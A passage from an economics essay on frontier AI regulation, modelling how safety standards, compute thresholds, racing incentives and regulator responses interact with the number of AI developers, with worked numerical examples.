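In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the provider raises total investment in safety or leaves it unchanged. Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, found in their model that a weak standard for the company using the AI model could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs and to the lack of competition and bargaining.

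This example uses invented numbers but has the same basic shape. The provider buys *q* units of safety training, which cost *q* − 1 in total, and earns fees of 10 − 9/*q*. Each extra unit costs the same but adds less to the fees than the one before.

| Safety training (*q*) | Fees | Cost | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 12 | 9.25 | 11 | −1.75 |

Without regulation, the provider chooses 3. If a regulator required 9, the provider would stay in the market but make a much smaller profit. At 12, it would lose money and leave, and customers would have no model.

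A moderate standard can raise the industry's total profits while lowering the provider's. The companies that use the model gain because they get a safer product or can spend less on safety themselves. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could subsidize the provider and recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it shows when a developer would leave the market but not how many would remain. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. If an AI model could cause a catastrophe, forcing it off the market might be the right outcome.

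### Do established developers gain when rivals pay more?

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*.

Suppose three established developers have already built their safety teams and have a net burden of 0.5, while newcomers have a net burden of 1. On the entry curve, ten developers enter when there are no rules, and each earns zero. At *s* = 4, newcomers enter only until the total reaches six. Each established developer then earns 10 − 6 − 2 = 2, because the rule costs it 2 but removes four competitors.

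The three established developers would gain even more from stricter rules, up to a point. At *s* = 7, no newcomer can break even, and each established developer earns 3.5. At *s* = 8, there are no newcomers left to exclude, and each one's profit falls to 3. Established developers would therefore want rules just strict enough to keep newcomers out. A binding promise to keep the rules that strict would make newcomers even less likely to enter in the hope that the rules will change.

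Urpelainen's *Frontrunners and Laggards* models a related strategy in environmental policy, in which companies voluntarily reduce their pollution to encourage regulation that makes entry harder for others. The regulator in the model wants what is best for society, and the companies' actions give it useful information about compliance costs. The strategy is therefore not always harmful, even though the companies adopt it for profit.

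Something similar may be happening in AI. Several developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, and the laws of California and New York now require large developers to have one. A company that already has a framework can comply more cheaply than one that has to write one. The same sequence would occur if the companies thought frameworks were a good idea, so it is not evidence of their motives.

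Regulation can also favour early entrants when nobody has lobbied for that advantage. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who developed the confidence model with colleagues, has written about this in connection with drug approval, in *Protection without Capture* (2004) and *Early-Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010). A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control, but even an honest regulator may have good reason to treat applicants differently. For example, patients with an untreated disease will press it to approve the first drug quickly, but few people will campaign for the fifth.

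Stern found the opposite for medical devices, where pioneers waited longer for approval than followers. Frontier AI could follow either pattern. Public demand for a powerful new model might speed up the first approval, or the regulator might take longer because it had never assessed such a model.

*Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the public supporters of approval regulation for frontier AI. Such support has led critics to suspect regulatory capture, in which AI companies seek rules that only they can afford to follow. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) warn more generally that poorly designed rules can raise barriers to entry and entrench established firms. Their research institute, CERRE, received support or input for the project from Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

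Meyers and de Streel suggest being sceptical when large established firms call for deregulation and smaller, younger firms oppose it. By the same reasoning, a proposal for stricter rules deserves suspicion if large developers support it, smaller ones oppose it, and most of its costs fall on the smaller ones.

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 does fairly well on the last part of this test, since it would put duties only on the largest developers, including Anthropic itself. But a company can also influence regulation by supporting a mild rule to avoid a stricter one. Anthropic's later draft bill, which one legal expert considered weaker than the FRONTIER Act, could reflect that motive or an honest preference for a single national law, so support for a bill is by itself poor evidence of capture.

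### Do thresholds protect competition?

Supporters of frontier regulation reply that its size thresholds exempt small developers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found that fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations by early 2025. It estimated that training with 10^26 operations costs around $100 million. A company that can spend that much on training can also afford a safety team.

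The argument is convincing for start-ups that adapt existing models or build small ones. It is less convincing for a company trying to reach the frontier, which may be exempt today but has to plan for the duties it will face if it succeeds. In the entry curve, *n* counts only frontier developers, so exempting everyone else changes neither *e* nor *n*. A threshold can therefore protect thousands of small companies while still shielding the leaders from their most serious challenger.

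A high threshold based on computing power could also miss dangerous models produced by smaller training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major regulation relies on the assumption that AI improves mainly through ever larger initial training runs, and that recent events have undermined that assumption. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models, but it would also cover the small developers that the exemption was meant to protect.

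For now, training costs probably keep out far more challengers than compliance costs do. Suppose compliance cost ten times The Future Society's highest estimate, or about $13 million for a $100 million model. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, they will rise by that much in about five weeks. A company that can keep raising money for training runs is unlikely to give up because of compliance costs. It might give up if a regulator could hold back its only model for a year, because investors would have to pay for the data centre during that year without knowing whether the model would ever go on sale.

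## Do more developers call for stricter rules?

Having more developers is a reason for stricter rules if each newcomer makes the others race harder, which happens in some economic models of AI competition but not in all. In one model where it does happen, limiting the speed of development reduces the danger much more than requiring extra safety work. The number of developers also affects how much a regulator can learn about the technology, but having more developers does not always help the regulator learn.

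### Why a crowded race can go faster

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that share the risk of a catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research, which makes its models stronger. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The race runs from the first AI that can do machine-learning engineering by itself to the first that outperforms human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them stood to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins the prize, and each developer can improve its chance of winning by finishing earlier.

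Delay makes this race safer because safety research has more time to advance before the most dangerous AI models arrive. If safety research made no progress, delay would only prolong the danger, and no developer in the model would slow down. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent that a catastrophe happens within a year.

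The *racing hurdle* is the amount of hazard that one more month of delay must remove before a racing developer will accept it. It equals

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

- *N* is the number of developers in the race.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, which is what a developer loses by receiving its gains a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- *κ* measures how much the prize depends on finishing early. Gan's value is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
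- *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, which is half when there are three of them. Each developer keeps its part of the rest whether or not it wins.

Suppose one of three developers considers waiting a month. It would lose 0.25 percent to discounting and another 0.075 × 2/3 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent, from a lower chance at the prize, where 2/3 is its rivals' combined chance of winning. Its total loss would be 2.75 percent. Because it controls only a third of the industry's hazard, waiting alone removes a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would remove at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

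A rule that delayed all three developers equally would leave their odds of winning unchanged, so the industry as a whole would accept the month's delay if it removed just 0.25 percent.

| Developers | Prize's share (*π*) | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
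| 3 | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 10.6% | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row almost stops capability research, which no government is likely to order. If a rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the best rule for three developers would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

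### How far to trust the percentages

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18-month race and the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose *κ* so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The row for three developers therefore repeats these assumptions, and only the other rows are results.

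If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle for three racing developers drops to 1.7 percent a month. That is still almost seven times the hurdle under a common rule, but the rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers, which do not assume a race like this one, give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed speed of the race.

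Gan's main version also assumes that a new developer adds no hazard unless developers change their speed, so four developers produce the same total hazard as three at the same speed. If each developer instead adds its own hazard, Gan's formula gives hurdles of 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so each developer may slow down slightly when a fourth joins. The total risk still rises with every added developer up to five, the largest number Gan calculates, because more developers are producing hazard.

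### Could a third rival calm the race?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the danger is greatest when there are two rival developers. In this model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown limit, disaster strikes all of them. The danger therefore depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

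In one of Polborn's examples, a developer would gain a tenth as much from winning as it would lose in a catastrophe, and a small technical advantage usually decides the winner. The chance of catastrophe is then about 42 percent with two developers, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. A slight edge is often enough to beat one rival but rarely enough to beat nine, so a developer gains less from recklessness when it has more rivals, while its own loss in a catastrophe hardly changes. These percentages are for the safest equilibrium with each number of developers. The model always has another equilibrium in which every developer is as reckless as possible.

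In both models, the reward for getting slightly ahead does not keep growing as more developers join. But in Gan's main version, each developer controls a smaller part of the danger when others join, so it has less reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, a developer can cause the catastrophe by itself, no matter how many others there are.

Which model fits better depends partly on whether the developers' risks are independent or shared. If five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of a disastrous mistake, such as letting someone steal a dangerous model, the chance of at least one disaster is 23 percent. If they all use the same method and that method has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance stays at 5 percent however many developers use it.

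Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that developers with similar technology are more likely to release AI too early in order to be first.

### Fewer developers with more resources

A year later, Polborn and two colleagues studied a different choice and concluded that more competition increases the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe rises.

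When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. They do so because a company that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe (UChicago Harris, 2026).

In an invented example, four companies are racing, and a fifth is deciding whether to join. The chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whether or not it joins, and each company would lose 10 in a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 20. The fifth company expects to lose 3 if it stays out. If it joins, it has a one-in-five chance of winning the prize and expects to lose only 0.2, because 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2. So it joins, although all five would be better off if nobody raced.

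More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. When the number of companies is below the critical number, more resources also reduce the danger, because companies spend part of the increase on safety. Above that number, they increase the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few developers. UChicago Harris reports that the researchers suggest combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

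The effect of a new developer also depends on how careful it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project sometimes makes society better off, partly because private companies become more careful in response. Gan's figures suggest that one careful developer has a limited effect. If one of three racing developers cut its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the others would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule. In that example, the careful developer replaces a reckless one. A public project that instead joined three racing companies would do less good if it created danger of its own.

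### Safety work and speed limits

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which calls for safety controls and audits but leaves each developer free to choose its speed. Suppose the audits led every developer to increase the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the developers would race faster, spending all of their remaining computing power on capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

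Developers speed up because, after extra safety work, delaying would remove less danger, while the prize for finishing first stays the same. They also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. In most of Gan's examples of this kind, faster racing cancels a quarter to a third of the improvement.

The model probably exaggerates this response. Its developers can use 25 percent of their computing power for safety and 75 percent for capability research, with nothing left for customers, because the model omits the revenue they earn from customers during the race. Real companies need that revenue, partly to pay for the research. Gan also does not measure how well the Accord's audits would work.

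The difference matters for a licence because stringency, *s*, covers both safety work and limits on speed. Requiring another test adds safety work, while capping the computing power used for capability research or making all developers wait limits speed. In Gan's model, doubling the number of tests would slow the race less than making everyone wait. A shared wait also harms each developer less than a wait imposed on it alone, because its competitors cannot go ahead in the meantime.

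### Slowing down without a rule

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how two companies might slow down together without any rule. Each company can race, slow down or pause at any moment. Meanwhile, safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate, which raises the level of capability that is safe. If the more advanced company exceeds that level, both face a disaster that would end their profits.

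If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If it is high, the companies can sustain *pacing*, in which they advance only as fast as safety does, and racing regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. The boundaries are hazards of

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*,

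where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at the rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate *β*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advanced at 0.9 of top speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress therefore makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger.

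In the middle range, both companies prefer pacing to racing. A regulator might then only need to convince each that the other will slow down, which is easier than forcing both to do something they do not want.

Secrecy makes this harder. Suppose a company sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, six months after building it. If safety advances at half the top speed, a company that secretly races can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. With a long enough lag, pacing breaks down in much of the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from having outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their unreleased models. A licence could require this tracking.

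Gan's model suggests a more radical form of openness, in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about improving capabilities. None could then get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule however many there were. In practice, developers would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use the rest.

Fudenberg and Koh consider only two companies. Each additional developer could secretly start a race, and someone has to watch its unreleased models. Kapelko (2026) notes in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* that breaches of an agreement are easier to observe when there are few developers.

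### What a regulator can learn from competitors

A regulator usually knows less about a new technology than the companies developing it. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) shows how more competition can leave the regulator even less informed. In the paper's model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology that could be useful or harmful. One established company dominates the existing market, and the others hope to replace it. The companies all know how good each one's new product would be, but the regulator doesn't, and the companies can only recommend for or against approval. Whichever company has the best product takes the whole market.

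The challengers earn nothing now, so any challenger that would win the new market recommends approval, even if the technology is harmful. The regulator therefore learns nothing about the technology's quality from their advice. The established company has profits to lose, so it recommends approval only if it would win the new market with a better product than its current one. The regulator can trust that recommendation. But the established company keeps quiet about a good technology that would help a rival. This is more likely to happen when there are more rivals, because one of them is then more likely to have the best product.

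For example, suppose each company's new product has an even chance of being better than the one now on the market, and the regulator approves the technology only if the established company advises it to.

| Companies | Chance that at least one new product is better | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

With five companies, a better product almost certainly exists, but the established company has the best one only a fifth of the time.

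The pattern reverses when there are so many companies that the regulator expects the best product to be good and approves the technology by default. More competition then leads to more approvals but makes warnings less effective. The regulator knows that the established company may object just to protect its profits, so it ignores the objection if any challenger asks for approval.

Callander and Li give the example of FM radio. In the 1930s, the dominant American radio company, RCA, told the regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and with early television. The regulator restricted FM, and the better technology took more than a decade longer to reach the public.

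One remedy in the model is to let the established company sell the new technology alone for a limited time. Suppose the company earns 1 a year now and would earn 3 a year from the new technology until a rival replaced it. If it values each year's profit at 90 percent of the previous year's, a four-year monopoly is just enough to make it recommend approval. For frontier AI, this would mean giving the leading developer four years without competition in return for an honest recommendation.

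A licensing regulator could avoid some of these problems by requiring evidence from developers instead of advice. Callander and Li say that their model does not apply where companies can give the regulator hard information or where small experiments are possible. It concerns technologies that are difficult to withdraw once released, and one of their examples is AI that escapes human control. Tests reveal little about a loss of control that has never happened, so a regulator would depend more on developers' opinions about that risk.

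### The case for more developers

With more developers, the regulator can compare more reports. If three companies report on the same risk and one of them lies, its report will disagree with the other two. With only two companies, the regulator can see that the reports conflict but not which one is false. Callander and Li recognise that three or more companies could expose a liar in this way, but they do not expect it to happen through lobbying, because companies with nothing to gain would not take part. A licensing authority, however, could require all of them to report.

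Comparing developers also helps the regulator judge how burdensome a rule would be. If one developer says a security measure would take two years to install, but two similar developers have installed it in six months, the regulator has good reason to doubt the claim. The comparison fails if all the developers agree to exaggerate, which is easier in a small group, or if they all misunderstand the same risk.

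The regulator also depends less on any one developer when there are several. When the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models in June 2026, customers could turn to other developers. A regulator with only one supplier would have to choose between tolerating a dangerous model and cutting off every hospital, bank and government office that relied on it. A sole supplier could also use its importance to resist regulation. Callander (2025) warns in *Regulating AI* that an industry's political standing grows with its market position.

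New companies can also bring new ideas. Meyers and de Streel observe that innovation in digital markets often comes from entrants rather than established firms. This argument is weaker for frontier AI than for software in general, because a start-up can invent a useful product using someone else's model. It is stronger if the newcomer tries a different way of building AI, especially one that turns out to be safer.

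An industry can also have too few companies willing to enter first. Choi and colleagues find that companies may delay entering a market so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. The first to enter bears the risk, but its rivals also benefit from what it learns. A newcomer can therefore be worth more to society than the profit it expects to make.

### What one more developer is worth

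The *social value of one more developer*, *v*, is society's net gain when another company starts operating at the frontier under the same rules. (It is unrelated to the speed ratio *v* in the model of safety pledges.) This gain counts the newcomer's own profit and the effects on customers, the public and rival developers, so business that the newcomer takes from rivals cancels out.

Suppose a newcomer's better and cheaper services are worth 4, after its costs, and the comparisons it allows the regulator to make are worth 1. A catastrophe would do 1,000 in harm. If the newcomer raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, the added expected harm is 2, and *v* is 3. If it raises the chance by 1 percentage point, the added expected harm is 10, and *v* is −5. The sign of *v* can therefore depend on a difference in risk that nobody can measure reliably.

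How much danger a newcomer adds depends on whether it makes mistakes of its own or only shares a risk that already exists, on whether the other developers speed up in response, and on the rules. If the rules require only audits, a newcomer may cause everyone to speed up. An enforced speed limit prevents this, so the same company could be a net loss to society under audits alone and a net gain under a speed limit.

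*v* also varies from one newcomer to the next. The second developer gives the regulator something to compare the first with and gives customers an alternative, but it also starts a race. A tenth developer adds little to the regulator's knowledge and may not speed the others up much, though it still brings its own risk of theft or accident.

The research does not establish whether *v* is positive or negative for frontier AI, but the sign affects how strict a regulator should be. If *v* is positive, society loses when stricter rules drive developers away, in addition to bearing the costs of compliance. If *v* is negative, society benefits when strict rules shrink the industry, so a regulator that cares only about the public has a reason to make the rules stricter than safety at each company would require.

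## How are stringency and the number of developers determined together?

Strict rules can keep developers out, and the number of developers can change how strict a regulator wants to be. Because each depends on the other, finding them requires solving two equations together.

The first is the entry curve. With a net burden, *e*, of 1, it is *n* = 10 − *s*, so each unit of stringency keeps out one developer. The second is the regulator's response:

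*s* = *S0* + *θn*.

*S0* is the regulator's baseline stringency, before it adjusts for the number of developers. The *response parameter*, *θ*, is how much stringency the regulator adds for each developer. As the number of developers grows, the regulator tightens the rules if *θ* is positive and loosens them if *θ* is negative.

An equilibrium is a combination of *n* and *s* that neither side wants to change. At that stringency no developer gains by entering or leaving, and with that many developers the regulator is content with its rules. Putting the second equation into the first gives

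*n* = (10 − *S0*)/(1 + *θ*).

### Two regulators with the same starting point

Suppose one regulator has *S0* = 2.5 and *θ* = 0.25. The equilibrium is *n* = 7.5/1.25 = 6, with *s* = 4. A second regulator has *S0* = 5.5 and *θ* = −0.25, which also gives *n* = 4.5/0.75 = 6 and *s* = 4. Someone who saw six developers and a stringency of 4 could not tell which regulator was in charge.

The difference appears when conditions change. Suppose demand for AI grows, so that the 10 in the entry curve becomes 12.

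| Regulator | Developers before | Stringency before | Developers after | Stringency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps stringency at 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Tightens (*θ* = 0.25) | 6 | 4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Softens (*θ* = −0.25) | 6 | 4 | 8.67 | 3.33 |

At a stringency of 4, two more developers enter, making eight. The tightening regulator then raises stringency to 4.5, at which only 7.5 developers can break even. Further adjustments get smaller, and the number of developers settles at 7.6. The softening regulator instead responds to eight developers by lowering stringency to 3.5, at which 8.5 can break even, and the number eventually settles at 8.67. The boom therefore adds fewer developers under the tightening regulator than it would if stringency stayed at 4, and more under the softening one.

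Since the number of developers must be a whole number, seven would enter under the tightening regulator and eight under either of the others. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, put the number of American companies producing frontier AI at five to ten. With so few companies, we could learn little from counting them about how the regulator responds to them.

### Does a newcomer help or harm the others?

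A newcomer competes with the other developers for customers, which costs each of them 1 in this model. It also changes the rules they all face.

Suppose a seventh developer joins six others. If the regulator responds by lowering stringency by 0.25, each of the six saves 0.25, or 1.5 in total. This saving is a public good for developers. Nobody pays the newcomer for it, so the newcomer ignores it when deciding whether to enter. If the regulator instead raises stringency by 0.25, each of the six pays 0.25 more, and the newcomer ignores that cost too.

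In both cases, competition affects established developers more than the change in the rules does. Each loses 0.75 overall when the regulator softens the rules and 1.25 when it tightens them. But a newcomer that sold to entirely different customers would take no business from them, so they would gain if its arrival led the regulator to soften the rules.

An established firm can even prefer a direct competitor to rules strict enough to keep that competitor out. In *Commitment in Environmental Policy as an Entry-Deterrence Tool*, a government may set a stringent emission fee to stop new firms from entering. Under certain conditions, such a fee is best for society, but the established firm would rather face the competitor.

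These effects reverse if public confidence makes *e* negative. Developers then profit from strict rules, so a newcomer that prompts the regulator to tighten the rules helps the others. When softer rules do benefit developers, they may still make the public less safe.

### Would more AI developers soften a regulator or provoke it?

The main reason to expect the rules to soften is that an industry can become too large to halt. Dijkstra (2002), in *Time Consistency and Investment Incentives in Environmental Policy*, gives the example of Schiphol airport near Amsterdam. In the 1990s, the Dutch government gave the airport an annual noise quota, but the airport scheduled so many flights that it had used up the quota by October. Enforcing the limit would have meant closing the airport for the rest of the year, so the government tolerated the violation.

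Schiphol is one large company, however, and the number of developers can affect enforcement separately from the size of the industry. A regulator can suspend one of ten suppliers more easily than one of two. In banking, according to the Bank of England paper *Too many to fail*, healthy banks can buy failed ones when few fail, but when many fail at once the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. Banks therefore have an incentive to take similar risks, so that they fail together. AI developers could likewise expect leniency if they all neglected the same precaution. Having more developers may thus make a regulator tougher on a single offender but more reluctant to enforce a rule that would stop them all.

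Lobbying may also soften the rules. More companies can pay for more lobbying, but each is also more tempted to let the others pay. In *Market competition, lobbying influence and environmental externalities*, Catola and D'Alessandro (2020) treat the number of firms as one factor in how well lobbying against environmental rules works.

The main reason to expect stricter rules as developers enter is that each new developer adds its own risk of an accident and may make the others race harder. Callander and Li also expect advice to become less trustworthy as the number of competitors grows, which could lead to stricter rules too.

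When inspection capacity is limited, adding developers could make the regime either stricter or looser. A regulator with 24 inspectors can assign four to each of six developers, but only two to each of twelve. It might compensate with blunt rules that need little inspection, such as a long compulsory wait before every release, or it might check less, which would loosen the regime in practice without changing the written rules. *Regulatory Uncertainty and FinTech Innovation* (Campello, Cong and Dietrich, 2025) models regulators of financial technology that must pay for imprecise information about new products, and finds that the rate of innovation depends on the regulator's budget and skills. Licensed private regulators, as in the markets that Bova and colleagues studied, could let inspection capacity grow with the industry.

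The regulator's response also depends on what companies invest in. In Dijkstra's model, a firm that expands its capacity gets a more generous limit on its output. In D'Amato and Dijkstra's *Adoption incentives and environmental policy timing under asymmetric information*, a firm that invests in cleaner technology gets a stricter emission quota, because it can now cut pollution more cheaply. Building data centres resembles expanding capacity, while developing better safety tools resembles investing in cleaner technology. Newcomers that bring mostly computing power may therefore lead a regulator to relax its rules, while newcomers that show how cheap a precaution is may lead it to require that precaution of everyone.

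Whether regulation loosens or tightens as an industry grows can depend on the type of rule. Suppose one more unit of output causes harm equal to *q*, the amount already produced, and gives the firm a benefit of 8 − *q*. The best output is 4, which the government can achieve with a limit of 4 or a tax of 4 per unit. If the firm expands and its benefit rises to 10 − *q*, the best limit and the best tax both rise to 5, so the limit is looser but the tax is heavier. By the same logic, a larger AI industry could get a higher cap on computing power or face a higher charge for using it.

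Nobody has measured *θ* for frontier AI, and the number of developers has probably changed too little to allow it. While customers can still switch between developers, regulators seem more likely to tighten the rules than to soften them, especially after an accident. Softening becomes more likely as the economy comes to depend on frontier AI as a whole, because a regulator that could close any one company could not then pause them all.

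### When two outcomes are both stable

A straight-line response as gentle as those above produces only one equilibrium, but a regulator that changes its rules abruptly can produce two. Suppose it believes that an industry of seven or more developers is too important to burden, so it sets *s* = 2 when *n* is at least 7 and *s* = 5 otherwise.

If developers expect a stringency of 2, eight enter, since 10 − 2 = 8. The regulator sets 2 when at least seven enter, so their expectation is correct. If they expect 5, only five enter and the regulator sets 5, so that expectation is also correct.

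One company entering or leaving would not move the market from one outcome to the other, but two doing so together would. With five developers, a sixth would lose 1, because 10 − 6 − 5 = −1. But if a sixth and a seventh entered together, the regulator would relax the rules, each developer would earn 10 − 7 − 2 = 1, and an eighth would follow. If one of the eight left, another company could take its place without a loss. If two left, the rules would tighten, the remaining six would each lose 1, and one more would leave, bringing the number to five.

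The regulator could choose between the two outcomes by making a believable announcement. If it says it will set stringency at 2 and companies believe it, eight will enter, and the regulator will then prefer 2. It needs no power to bind itself, but each company has to believe that the others believe the announcement too, since a company that entered alone would lose money. An announcement of 3 would not work unless the regulator could commit to it. Seven developers would enter if they believed it, but the regulator would then prefer 2, and companies that foresaw this would ignore the announcement.

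Established developers may prefer the stricter outcome. If their net burden is 0.5 instead of 1, as in the earlier example of three companies that already had safety teams, each earns 10 − 8 − 1 = 1 in the larger industry and 10 − 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 in the smaller one. They would then have a reason to encourage the belief that strict rules are coming.

Environmental economists have found similar pairs of outcomes. *Emission caps and investment in green technologies* (Biais and Landier, 2025) models a government that decides whether to cap emissions after firms have chosen whether to invest in clean technology. Early investment makes later investment cheaper for everyone. The price of solar electricity, for instance, fell from 46 to 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2010 and 2023, while capacity grew 35-fold. If firms expect a cap, they invest, the cap becomes affordable and the government imposes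 it. If they expect no cap, they don't invest, clean technology stays expensive and the government doesn't impose one.

The European Union's plan to ban new combustion-engine cars from 2035 shows the second pattern. Few carmakers invested enough to prepare, so the ban became very costly to carry out and the EU began to weaken it. The Paris climate agreement may show the first pattern. Biais and Landier cite research which found that firms' expectations of climate regulation had been falling before the agreement but rose the year after it, when firms also sharply increased their efforts to cut emissions. Governments ratified the agreement within about a year, whereas slow ratification had damaged the credibility of the earlier Kyoto protocol.

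In the model, an investment fund that controls enough firms can move everyone to the cleaner outcome, just as two AI developers entering together could change the regulator's rules. But if harm rises rapidly with pollution, there may be only one outcome, because low investment would leave so much pollution that the government would impose a cap anyway. Similarly, AI developers could not count on leniency if neglecting safety made the danger too great for any government to ignore.

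Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, shows how a company experiences such a situation. Suppose automated testing costs a developer 4 and saves it 1 on every required test. If every developer buys it, the regulator requires six tests and each developer gains 2. If nobody does, the regulator requires two tests, and a developer that bought it would lose 2. Each company faces regulatory uncertainty because it can't predict what its competitors will do.

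Karp finds that only one outcome is possible if the government commits in advance to using tradable pollution permits, even if it sets the number of permits later. As more firms invest, permits get cheaper and investing becomes less attractive, so firms no longer want to copy one another. A government could issue tradable permits for computing power, but developers could hardly trade safety tests. Karp also shows that two outcomes can shrink to one when firms have slightly different private information, so the worked model, which assumes everyone has complete information, may overstate how often two outcomes are possible.

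### Published models of regulation and entry

The published model closest to the worked model is Xu and Lee's (2018) model of a pollution tax, in *Environmental policies with excess burden of taxation in free-entry mixed markets*. It has a state-owned firm and *n* private firms that enter until their profits reach zero. A higher tax reduces *n*. When the government sets the tax after firms enter, it chooses a higher tax if there are more firms, so *θ* is positive. The result is the same when the government sets the tax at the same time as firms enter, so it is comparable to the equilibrium here.

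In the simplest version, where tax revenue has no extra value to the government, the tax is *n*/(3 + 2*n*). If the cost of entry is 1/54, three private firms enter and the tax is 0.33. If the cost falls to 1/150, six enter and the tax rises to 0.40. If the tax had stayed at 0.33, nine would have entered. The regulator's response therefore halves the increase in the number of firms, a larger effect than in the worked model, where 1.6 developers enter instead of 2.

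A regulator that has only one tool may have to make it stricter than the harm alone would justify. In *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure*, the best pollution tax can exceed the damage from one more unit of pollution. Gautier and Fikru explain in a review of this literature that the higher tax also holds back excessive entry. Adding a licence fee can work better, because the fee limits the number of firms and so allows a lower tax. In the worked model with the larger market, a fee of 2 would keep *n* at 6 without any increase in stringency, since 12 − 6 − 4 − 2 = 0. An AI regulator worried about too many developers racing each other could in principle charge for licences instead of adding tests that don't improve safety.

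Formal models of AI markets and regulation usually hold either the strictness of the rules or the number of developers fixed. Gan takes the number of developers as given, and Laufer and colleagues take the safety minimums as given. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) compares policies for a market with one AI provider and two customer firms. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), regulators, developers and users all adapt to one another, and users who trust AI only if its regulators are effective can bring about good regulation, provided that it isn't too expensive. But developers in that model choose whether to make safe products, not whether to enter the market. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a second developer does decide whether to enter, and the first can keep it out by making its own model less open or charging a low fee. Entry there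 is limited by the first developer's strategy rather than by a safety regulator's response.

None of these models of AI lets stringency and the number of developers adjust to each other. The environmental models do, but pollution usually rises with output, whereas an AI developer could cause a catastrophe before selling anything.

### What the worked model leaves out

The worked model treats all developers alike. If the leading company closed and a much weaker one took its place, *n* would not change, but a regulator might loosen the rules considerably. In practice, *θ* would depend on which companies entered as well as how many.

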